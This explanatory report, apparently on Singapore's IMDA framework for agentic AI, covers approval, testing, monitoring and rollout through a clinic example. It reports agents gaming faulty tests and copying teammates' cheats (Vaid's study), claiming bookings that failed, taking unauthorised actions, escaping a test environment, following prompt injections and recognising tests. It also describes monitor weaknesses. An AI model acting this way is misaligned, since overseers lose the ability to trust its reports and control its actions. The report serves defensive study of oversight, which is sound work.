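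*Response time* is IMDA's other measure. A short time may indicate automation bias or fatigue, and an extremely short one is convincing evidence, because nobody can read a 300-word plan in two seconds. In less extreme cases, response time depends heavily on how the request is designed. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers decided faster with the combined summary than with the full log, and their decisions were at least as good. A long time may only mean that the reviewer was on the phone. The clinic should therefore compare response times for similar requests shown in the same way, and look for changes over a shift or several months.

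IMDA also suggests using data analytics to find reviewers whose decisions deviate significantly from the norm. This could reveal a reviewer who approves everything, but if nearly everyone on the team does so, it would flag a careful reviewer instead. Reviewers may also handle different kinds of request, so someone who checks only large payments should probably refuse more often than someone who checks routine bookings.

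All these measures become less useful if managers turn them into targets. Reviewers who must reach a 2% override rate can refuse a few harmless requests, and those who must spend at least 20 seconds on each request can wait before they click.

### Why an agent's stated reasoning can mislead

An approver who doubts a request may look at the agent's explanation. Many models write out reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Version 1.5 warns that this text is not analogous to human reasoning and may not faithfully explain what the agent did. For example, the agent might attribute a candidate's high ranking to experience when the real cause was a hidden note in the CV.

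IMDA cites a 2025 study by Anthropic for this warning. In such tests, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint at the answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time.

Later work confirms that the problem persists, though it varies with the model and situation. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that, in tests on newer models, every Claude model tested was more likely to acknowledge following a hint when the hint was wrong than when it was right. Many recent models also show users only a summary of their reasoning, so an approver may be reading a summary of reasoning that already omits the real cause.

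Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for such causes without planting hints. Their software finds unexpected behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts, changes one part of the prompt and runs the model again. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. Most of their tests used models without a visible chain of thought, but they also tested reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from the visible reasoning, including some cases where the model's explanation was unfaithful.

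Deployers can use this method too. If a recruitment agent attributes a low score to a lack of experience, the company can remove an employment gap from the CV and run the agent again several times. If the score rises sharply, the gap probably affected it, whatever reason the agent gave. This takes too long to do for every request but would work well in an audit.

Stated reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. This may be less true of some newer models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

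An approver can therefore treat the agent's reasoning as a source of warnings. If an agent writes that it intends to get around a spending limit, that is a good reason to refuse its request. A reassuring explanation is a much weaker reason to approve, because it may omit whatever caused the action. Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations, partly so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the check less accurate.

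### When nobody can approve

In version 1.5, IMDA recommends denying the action by default when the approval system fails, for example because human supervisors are unreachable or the agent attempts a new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy.

Suppose the clinic's agent asks to cancel a morning's appointments at 11 p.m., when nobody is on duty. The software holds the request and rejects it if nobody answers within an hour. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could wait until the staff had gone home. A rule-based control should enforce this process, not an instruction in the agent's prompt.

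Claude Code has a similar fallback in the mode that uses automated checks. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. When it is running without a user interface, the software ends the process because there is nobody to ask.

Denying actions by default prevents some useful work. Hossain and colleagues tested software that blocked an action whenever its records were too incomplete to judge it. Agents completed 76.7% of legitimate tasks when part of the records was missing, compared with at least 83% when the records were complete. In a real organisation, the amount of work lost would depend on how often approvers are away and how many new kinds of action the agent attempts.

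Refusing an action can also cause harm. If a patient reports chest pain and the agent needs approval to alert a doctor, the clinic cannot safely leave the request until morning. It could authorise that one alert in advance and have the software give the patient an emergency number immediately. For less urgent requests, the clinic could name a second approver for evenings and weekends, so that a patient doesn't lose an open appointment because one receptionist is off duty.

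## Testing agents before deployment

Testing lets a deployer find some of an agent's mistakes before they reach an approver or a customer. IMDA is firmer about testing than about most safeguards. It says organisations "should" test agents for safety and security before deployment, although it says only that they "can consider" what exactly to test for. Ordinary software tests and tests for language models still apply, but IMDA advises deployers to adapt them, because an agent can do harm through its tools as well as give wrong answers.

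### Why the final result is not enough

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's agent to move an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday. In one test run, the agent books Thursday and then cancels Tuesday. In another, it cancels Tuesday first. Both runs end with the same calendar, so a tester who checks only the calendar would pass both. But if someone else takes the Thursday slot after the agent cancels Tuesday and before it books Thursday, the second method leaves the patient with no appointment.

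*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to a reservation that belongs to Bob. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The reservation is valid and the request is complete, but the agent never checks whose reservation it is. Its instructions required it to identify the user, and the tool required a reservation number, but neither stated that the reservation had to belong to that user.

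The researchers built software to find such faults. A language model collects business rules from the agent's instructions and tool definitions, and adds rules that such a business would normally have. The software turns each rule into a test with a starting situation and a required behaviour. A simulated customer then talks to the agent while the software checks the messages, tool calls and changes to the data.

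The software produced 551 tests for airline, retail and telecom agents. The agents broke 89 of the rules when running on one model and 121 when running on another. In about 60% of the runs with a violation, the final state alone was not enough to detect it.

The simulated customer's behaviour greatly affected how many violations the software found. On the first model, it found 89 when it used its strategies for steering the conversation, but only six without them. A clinic that tests its agent only with simple, cooperative patients may therefore miss most of the agent's faults. The clinic should also read the rules before relying on the results, because a model inferred some of the rules and the clinic may not want them all.

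### Four things to test

IMDA suggests four things to test for. IMDA already named the first three in the summary of version 1.0.

| What to test | What the tester wants to know | A test for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | Does the agent complete the task accurately? | Ask it to move a check-up, then compare the calendar with the request |
| Policy compliance | Does it follow its SOP and ask for approval when required? | Ask it to cancel a whole day's list, then check that it waits for a person |
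| Tool calling | Does it call the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order? | Check that it secures the new slot before it gives up the old one |
| Robustness | How does it respond to errors and unusual cases? | Make the calendar return an error halfway through a booking |

An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a single overall score can be misleading. When the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three agents for data leaks, no agent was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Agents that completed a task often opened information they didn't need or sent information to the wrong people.

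Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes three kinds of leak that the clinic could test for. The agent may fail to recognise that information is sensitive, such as a password it includes in a message. It may overlook who will receive the information, and send a patient a note meant for staff. It may also break a rule specific to the organisation, such as a clinic's policy against discussing patients' appointments with their relatives.

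The two institutes also found mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did. A robustness test should therefore compare the agent's messages with the record of its tool calls. If the calendar rejects a booking and the agent still texts "Your appointment is confirmed", the patient will turn up for an appointment that doesn't exist.

### The whole workflow: the Google sandbox

IMDA recommends testing an agent's entire workflow, including its reasoning and tool calls, because the agent may take many steps without human involvement. Version 1.5 illustrates this with a trial of computer use agents by Google, CSA, GovTech Singapore and IMDA. The trial began in August 2025 and lasted about four months. According to CSA's *AI Agents* (2026), it covered three possible public-sector uses: checking government websites for faults, testing chatbots for safety, and helping citizens apply for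 social assistance.

The website agent found inactive pages and filler text that the testers had planted. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the chatbot-testing agent entered prompts with close to full accuracy across languages and formats. But it read the screen through screenshots and struggled to copy longer replies accurately. Anyone who judged a chatbot by those copies could mistake the agent's errors for the chatbot's. At first, the model's own content filters also interrupted the tests by blocking prompts that looked harmful.

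The testers gave the social assistance agent personal details that the application did not require, to see whether it would leave them out. In "a significant number of cases" it included some of them, though it occasionally asked a person to confirm first. When the testers examined its reasoning at each step, they found that it had sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it received.

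IMDA notes that such findings allow deployers to write more specific safeguards into the prompt. For example, the deployer could tell the agent that it may leave information out. A firmer solution is to use ordinary software to give the agent only the details needed for the form. Either way, the deployer should then repeat the test, because the agent's stated reasoning may not have revealed the real cause.

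The agents also sometimes followed prompt injections, which the testers placed where an attacker plausibly might, such as in advertisements on web pages. According to Fintech News Singapore, the injected text could make an agent treat the malicious action as necessary to reach its own goal. The social assistance agent occasionally went to other, potentially malicious websites after mistaking text on a page for an instruction.

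The chatbot-testing agent had to read replies from other companies' chatbots, which exposed it to a less obvious threat. The testers tried a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions, and in some instances the agent opened whatever web address it received. A list of permitted websites would limit this. IMDA advises basing attacks on the agent's particular use, and this case supports that advice, because a standard set of hostile web pages might not have exposed the problem.

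IMDA's account includes no failure rates, so it is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often such agents fail. Google sells AI models and agents, so it had an interest in the trial's outcome.

### Realistic tests and real access

IMDA recommends testing agents in an environment that mirrors the live one as closely as possible, while weighing this realism against the risk of giving an agent access to real systems too early. For example, if a clinic connects an untested agent to its text-message service, a test can send real patients the wrong appointment date.

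The clinic can avoid this by using a copy of its calendar, invented patients and a text-message service that only records what the agent would have sent. But simulated tools may be too reliable, because they respond at once and never reach a usage limit. In the Google trial, the agent worked with real chatbots, some of them in a staging environment (a separate copy of a service used for testing). This let the testers see how it handled slow pages, usage limits and other errors.

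Even a closed test environment needs protection. According to Chee, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from one. In November, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Securing AI testing environments* set out precautions for organisations that test agents' hacking or cyber defence abilities. The precautions include limiting permissions, using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. The paper also cautions against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

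A clinic can apply the same principle without a laboratory by giving the agent a credential that works only on the copied calendar. If a wrong setting then points the agent at the live calendar, the live calendar will reject the credential.

The clinic can make its tests more realistic in steps, starting with simulated tools and moving to a staging copy once the agent passes. It might then let the agent read live bookings but not change them. This protects the calendar but exposes real patients' data, so the clinic should restrict what the agent can read and send even during this test.

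### What repeated runs can show

An agent may act differently each time it receives the same request. IMDA therefore advises running many tests, repeating them and varying the data. Repeating one request shows how stable the agent is. If it handles a request correctly 90% of the time, it will probably pass a single test, but it has only a 43% chance of passing eight in a row. Varying the requests reveals situations the agent handles badly every time. IMDA also suggests making small changes to the input, such as rewording it.

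Detecting rare failures takes many test runs. If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is about 4.9%. A clinic that gets this result can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. If the agent then handles 10,000 tasks, a 1% rate would mean about 100 failures.

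Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The clinic would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring that bound down to 0.1%. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only a 26% chance of appearing in a test of 300. For a failure that would be unacceptable even at that rate, such as a very large payment, a rule-based limit offers much better protection than more testing.

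The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the clinic gets its 300 runs by running 30 requests ten times each. If the agent always treats a given request the same way, the clinic has effectively run only 30 tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. The requests must also resemble those the agent will receive, because testing only in formal English would show little about how it will handle a patient who mixes English and Mandarin.

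When a test finds a failure, the developers usually change the agent. The tests it passed earlier were run on the old version, so the clinic has to rerun the whole set, not just the test that failed.

### Data boundaries at City Developments

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, learned from rerunning tests that fixing an agent can break something else. Its managers look up business data with an agentic chatbot called CityInsights. A supervising agent checks each user's role and passes the question to a specialist agent for the relevant domain. For example, someone with access only to property data should not be able to get a hotel's revenue.

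CDL hired the consultancy Knovel Engineering to test this before launch, as part of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Knovel tested seven accounts with different access rights against four domains, giving 28 combinations. It asked questions within and outside each account's access rights, as well as ambiguous questions and questions that crossed domains. It then compared the replies with those an authorised account received.

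The chatbot generally blocked direct attempts to get restricted data. It also refused an indirect request at the start of a session, but complied when Knovel asked the same question in a new session after several legitimate requests. Neither a long conversation nor indirect wording was enough alone. The chatbot also sometimes confirmed or corrected a restricted figure when the tester offered a partly correct one.

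A test that asked only one question per session would have missed this failure. The failure also suggests that the access check depended partly on how a model interpreted the conversation, not just on the user's login.

Knovel also reports that the chatbot gave inconsistent answers. Differently worded questions about the same property returned an average remaining lease of 0.02 and 0.0177 years. That difference could be rounding, but in other cases the chatbot replied "unknown" although the database held a value.

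CDL then made repairs, and Knovel tested the chatbot again. The access failure was gone and the figures were consistent, but the chatbot now refused to explain its reasoning, although it had explained it properly before. The repair had made it treat such questions as out of scope. This is a reason to keep a *regression suite*, a fixed set of tests that the deployer repeats after every change to check that earlier functions still work.

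The tests covered about 1,000 interactions. CDL's staff spent roughly 50 hours on them and Knovel's about 240, including the second round. That is a modest expense for a large company but would be a considerable one for a clinic. Knovel graded each test pass or fail but published no failure rate, so other deployers cannot tell how often the chatbot leaked data before the fix.

### Testing agents together

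IMDA recommends testing the whole system as well as each agent. System tests can check, for example, for competitive behaviour between agents and how the other agents respond when an attacker compromises one of them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats communication failures between agents as a separate category.

In Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating, each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Its instructions were not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Cheating included writing code that simply returned the wrong answer the test expected. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

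Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier code. An automated check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted code that cheated. Even in the first round, before there was any code to read, 33% of agents cheated, largely because of one sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents who worked alone and were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it.

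Seeing a single accepted cheat had an even larger effect, though it varied by model.

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Even if the runs were independent, by the earlier calculation 84 runs without cheating are compatible with a cheating rate of about 3.5%. The ranking may also depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

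The AI reviewer in the study approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. When the record stated that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

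Cheating also carried over to new work, but less when a new agent took over. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent continued with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks of 256 agents, where no code was labeled "accepted", none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

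Every task in the study was a programming problem with one faulty test, most experiments used a single model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The percentages therefore do not predict how a clinic's agents would behave together.

Vaid suggests that evaluations should let agents see other agents' graded work, and that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests. A clinic could adapt the first idea by showing its billing agent a planted record in which another agent charged a patient a cancellation fee without authority and the system accepted the charge. The clinic could then see whether the billing agent copies the charge, ignores it or reports it.

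### Using models to grade agents

Grading 300 test runs of 40 steps each would take a person more than 33 hours at ten seconds per step. IMDA suggests using different methods for different parts of the workflow. Fixed rules can check structured tool calls, such as whether the agent used the right patient number, while a person or a language model evaluates free text. Someone still has to review each run as a whole, because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable on its own.

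IMDA notes that current industry solutions use models or agents to evaluate other agents, with some human review. Automated judges also make mistakes, which matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good runs. If 10 of 1,000 runs are failures, it will flag eight failures and about 20 good runs, and miss two failures. Staff who review only the flagged runs will correct the false alarms but won't see the two missed failures.

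Reviewing a sample of the unflagged runs helps a little. In Vaid's study, a second set of reviewers read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest, without knowing which experimental condition each came from. These reviewers were also language models, and a 10% sample has only a one in ten chance of including any particular missed failure. A deployer can measure the judge more directly by testing it, like a human approver, on cases whose right answers the deployer already knows. Vaid's automated detector needed correction, since 22% of the submissions it flagged in the first experiment were not cheats. After a revision, almost all the submissions it flagged were cheats.

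A judge built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, and any judge that reads the agent's account of its work may accept that account as true. In the Singapore and South Korean tests, automated judges sometimes misinterpreted what had happened, and the institutes recommend more detailed grading criteria. Some simulated users also swapped roles with the agent and began to act as the assistant. Testers can learn nothing about the agent from such a run, so they should discard it instead of counting it as a pass.

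### When an agent recognises a test

The two institutes also observed agents behaving as if they knew they were in a simulation. An agent that recognises a test may act more carefully than it would with real patients, or take more risks because it treats the consequences as imaginary. More runs will not solve this problem, because three hundred runs without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only if the agent behaves the same way after launch.

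The clinic can remove obvious clues that the agent is being tested, such as a patient called "Test Patient 1", an empty calendar or a request that arrives every five seconds. It can also copy the structure of real bookings and invent the names, which makes the test more convincing without exposing patients. But a tester can't prove that no clues remain, and an agent that never mentions a test may still have recognised one. Comparing its behaviour before and after launch can reveal a change, which is one reason IMDA also recommends testing after launch.

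### The Starter Kit and accredited testers

On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, a guide for organisations that have to turn this advice into actual tests. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes its four steps, which a clinic could apply as follows:

1. **Identify risks.** The clinic decides that the worst likely failures are a lost appointment and a leaked record.
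2. **Design tests.** It writes requests that could cause each failure, including some from people who pretend to be the patient.
3. **Analyse results and logs.** It checks which records the agent opened and which tools it called, even when the booking is correct.
4. **Monitor and retest.** It repeats the tests after changes and adds new ones based on real mistakes.

Like the framework, the kit emphasises what the agent does throughout a task. Chee reports that testers are to examine which information an agent accessed, what it decided, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. IMDA developed the kit with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. Several of these companies sell agents, so they helped shape the tests that customers may run on those agents.

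The kit extends IMDA's earlier *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which is for applications such as chatbots. The earlier kit covers five risks, how much testing different contexts require, and what scores are good enough. The last two matter at least as much for agents, since a failure rate that is tolerable for summarizing meetings may be far too high for making payments.

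A deployer without the skills to test its agents can hire a testing firm, but may not know which firms are competent. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 to help with this. The AI Verify Foundation runs the programme and named the first five accredited firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

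Applicants for accreditation undergo technical, operational and financial evaluations. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the earlier kit for language model applications. It also considers the firm's track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must reapply.

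IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne. The clinic should therefore ask whether a firm's accreditation covers agents that use tools, or only chatbots. It should also ask who will design the tests, because an accredited firm that knows nothing about clinics may not think to test what happens when a patient's relative phones to ask about an appointment.

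The foundation says that accreditation recognises the tester and does not certify that a system is safe. The assessment does not cover emergent risks, differences in deployment or risks from integration with other companies' systems. These exclusions matter more for an agent than for a simple chatbot, because an agent's failures often arise where it connects to other systems. The deployer remains responsible for deciding whether to accept the residual risk. The assessment also covers the system only as it was when tested. If the clinic switches to a new model a week later, it can't assume that the results still hold.

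## Gradual rollout, monitoring and control of changes

An agent that passes its tests can still fail once real people use it. IMDA's reasons are that agents adapt to conditions that change after launch, and that some failures, such as miscoordination between agents, may appear only over time. Both versions of the framework therefore advise deployers to consider releasing an agent gradually. The wording on monitoring is firmer, in that organisations "should" monitor and log an agent's behaviour continuously after launch.

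OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first allowed only limited, monitored use by its own staff. The model sometimes took actions that users had not authorised, which pre-launch tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. If the model had been widely released, the same failures could have happened many more times and caused harm before anyone noticed them.

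### Starting small

IMDA suggests that deployers limit a rollout by starting with trained or experienced users, a few secure tools, or lower-risk internal systems. The clinic could do all three by letting two trained receptionists use the appointment agent on one doctor's calendar, without giving the agent access to the text-message service.

Starting small limits the harm from an unknown fault but also makes the fault harder to find. If the agent gets 2% of bookings wrong and handles all 1,000 of the clinic's weekly bookings, about 20 patients will be affected. In a pilot of 50 bookings, the expected number is one, but there is a 36% chance that all 50 go well and the clinic does not discover the fault.

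The pilot may also be too easy a test, because trained receptionists write clearer requests than patients do, and staff cannot observe how the agent would misuse the text-message service until it has access to it. Each new group of users, tool or system therefore needs its own period of close observation. IMDA does not say how long a stage should last or what result should end it. The clinic could set a threshold in advance, such as 300 bookings without a serious error before patients can message the agent directly.

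### GovTech's coding assistants

GovTech followed this approach with AI coding assistants. In October 2025 it introduced Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, both of which can plan and carry out programming tasks. It added Claude Code in April 2026. Before the rollout, GovTech tested for common failures and threats, including hallucination, manipulation of the agent and compromised MCP servers.

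In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the assistants, since the agency could train this smaller group more easily than the whole government. Employees could not connect the assistants to any MCP server, so the assistants had only their built-in abilities. Employees could also use them only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access.

GovTech used this time to build controls for the next phase. It set up central logging and monitoring, and tried out a procedure that let developers connect to approved MCP servers from inside a sandbox. Testers then attacked these safeguards to see whether they worked. This separate trial was necessary because GovTech could not learn how the agents would behave with MCP from a phase without it.

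The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case in May 2026. GovTech planned to extend the assistants to developers in other government agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. It would add MCP connections on a separate schedule, starting with the design tool Figma, and offer them to its own staff before the rest of the government. New users would therefore not receive every new tool at once, which makes it easier to trace a problem to its cause.

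GovTech also learned from the first phase which controls were too cumbersome. Developers can now choose a sandbox built into their operating system, where an agent may run some commands without asking for approval each time. GovTech also no longer requires complex development environments on each developer's machine, and it routes MCP connections through a Cloudflare-managed gateway where possible. These changes remove some approval requests that people might have stopped reading, but the sandbox now has to contain mistakes that a careful approver might have caught. IMDA's account gives no incident or error rates, so it does not show whether the agents caused fewer problems than they would have in an immediate full release.

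Agents' speed is one reason to build such controls early. GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* explains that agents can write thousands of lines of code within minutes, too fast for the manual reviews that government developers used to rely on. GovTech is taking a similar approach with AI Assistant Desk, which some public officers were testing in June before a wider release. Malay Mail (2026) reports that AI Assistant Desk's controls can stop an agent from deleting files or emailing outsiders, and will stay in place if GovTech replaces the underlying AI tools.

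### Deciding what to log

Monitoring starts with a record of the agent's actions. IMDA advises deployers to decide first how they will use this record, because stopping an agent in time requires different information from tracing a fault later. Deployers should prioritise high-risk activities, such as database changes or financial transactions.

Version 1.5 adds advice to monitor several layers: the conversation between user and agent, the agent's calls to its tools, and the model's reasoning. If a patient asks a clinic's booking agent for a Thursday appointment and gets one on Tuesday, the clinic can compare these layers. If the agent entered Tuesday in its tool call, it misread the request or lost track of it, but if it entered Thursday, the fault is probably in the calendar. The model's reasoning may help explain a wrong call, though it can omit the real cause.

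IMDA also suggests connecting agent logs to a company's existing monitoring systems, using standards such as OpenTelemetry, a common format for tracing a request through several programs. The clinic could then follow one booking from the patient's message through the agent to the calendar and the text-message service, without matching four logs by hand.

Version 1.5 also adds *log immutability*, meaning that nobody can delete the record of a failure. The clinic could let the agent add log entries but not change or remove them, and keep a copy on a system the agent cannot reach. Software can also store with each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match, which reveals the change but does not prevent it. A permanent log also keeps any sensitive data it records, so the clinic should record a patient's reference number instead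 of the full message where that is enough.

### Matching alerts to responses

Nobody can read every entry in a busy agent's log, so IMDA recommends automatic alerts. Both versions of the framework describe three methods. Fixed thresholds detect events the deployer has defined, such as attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls. *Anomaly detection* uses statistics or machine learning to find unusual behaviour. The deployer can also have other agents watch for inconsistencies.

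Each method has a different weakness. A threshold catches only the problems someone thought to define. Anomaly detection can find failures that nobody foresaw, but it also flags harmless events that are new, such as the first patient to book for a family of six. A monitoring agent can detect errors in meaning, such as a confirmation text that contradicts the calendar, but it also makes mistakes.

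The deployer then decides what each alert should trigger. IMDA advises including some human review in proportion to the risk. The clinic's plan might look like this:

| What the monitor detects | Method | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A routine booking takes 60 steps instead of the usual six | Anomaly detection | Staff review it at the end of the day |
| A confirmation text gives a different date from the calendar | Monitoring agent | The software holds the text until someone checks it |
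| The agent tries to open medical notes | Fixed threshold | The software pauses the agent and calls the manager |
| The agent starts to export the whole patient list | Fixed threshold | The software ends the run and cancels the agent's credential, and staff take bookings by phone |

The clinic needs a fallback for when it terminates the agent, because patients will still need appointments. It should rehearse switching to phone bookings, since receptionists who have not taken them for a year may be slow.

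Version 1.5 also recommends using monitoring results to update training data and tests. If the agent confuses two patients with the same name, the clinic can add such a pair to the tests it repeats after every change. OpenAI found that improving a model's performance on tests derived from real incidents also made it behave more safely in use.

### Why most alerts are false

Because harmful actions are rare, most alerts from even an accurate monitor are false. A company's agents might carry out 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise nine real alerts and about 100 false ones each day. Only about 8% of its alerts would be real, and it would miss one harmful action a day.

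| Monitor | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% | 9 hours |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

Most of the workload comes from false alarms. Catching nearly every harmful action adds few alerts, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would create a full day's work for ten people.

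Nine hours of review is a little more than one person's shift, but the company needs more staff than that because agents also run at night and at weekends. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. Eleven false alarms for every real one would also encourage alert fatigue.

Even an attentive reviewer may respond to an alert too late. If an agent acts every two seconds and an alert waits half an hour for review, the agent takes another 900 actions in that time. The company could halt the agent automatically at every alert, but this would interrupt legitimate work about 100 times a day.

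A better compromise is to check the most dangerous actions before they run and review the others afterwards. If 2,000 of the daily actions are payments or deletions, the same monitor would wrongly stop about two of them a day, few enough for a person to check each one immediately. The less serious alerts could wait until morning if the company can still undo those actions then.

### How well automated monitors perform

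Researchers have tested several kinds of monitor since early 2026, and false alarms are a problem for many of them. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from mainstream safety monitors in four test settings. In each setting, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs. Unsafe runs are probably much rarer in ordinary work than in such tests, so a larger share of alarms would be false in ordinary work.

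Yan and colleagues trained software to put likely false alarms at the front of the review queue, so that staff can clear them. Raising the monitor's cutoff would discard real alarms along with false ones, because both received similar scores. When reviews were limited to 5% of the alarms, the software found a third more false ones than the best existing method tested. Every alarm stays in place until a person decides whether to clear it.

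General-purpose language models can be poor monitors. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested them on watching a group of agents step by step and catching failures as they happen. They raised false alarms on 43% to 98% of safe runs. A small model trained for the task did so on 2.4%, and located the failing step in about 60% of unsafe runs. A deployer that uses a general-purpose model to watch its agents could therefore get an alarm on almost every run.

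Some failures leave few traces for a monitor to find. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied *silent failures*, in which an agent stops before the task is done, reports no error and gives a fluent reply. The study used simulated airline and retail customers and judged success by the final state of the database. A language model judging the runs called 99% of them failures, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating real failures from successes.

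A monitor that read the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, did better. Given one failed run and one successful run, it would rate the failed one as more suspicious about 79% of the time. This fell to 62% for failures in which no tool had returned an error, against 50% for guessing. A deployer that buys access to a closed model usually cannot read these activations.

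The same study shows that alerts are much less useful when agents rarely fail. If a monitor catches 63% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good runs, a quarter of flagged runs are actual failures when 5% of all runs fail, but only 6% are when 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting the threshold by the number of alerts staff can handle, and using the monitor to rank runs for human review rather than replace it.

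Simple monitors work well for some failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that measures how often a coding agent returns to the same states, a sign that the agent is stuck in a loop. At a strict setting, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alerts were correct. The study suggests using the strict setting for automatic action, such as resetting the agent, and the looser one for alerting a person. This fits IMDA's advice to match the response to the alert. But the monitor triggered too often on two other sets of tasks, so deployers would have to test it on their own agents first.

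Fixed rules can also avoid false alarms where a deployer can define a violation exactly. A rule-based monitor in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) flagged none of the 50 harmless conversations in each case study, although with a sample that small the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The monitor also blocked every violation the agent committed, but its design guarantees this as long as the software extracts the facts of a conversation correctly.

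The most detailed figures from real work come from Anthropic, which tested the automated check in Claude Code on 10,000 actions by its own employees' agents. The check's fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases of overstepping. A second stage, which examined the flagged actions more carefully, reduced the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

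With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not clearly agreed to a deletion.

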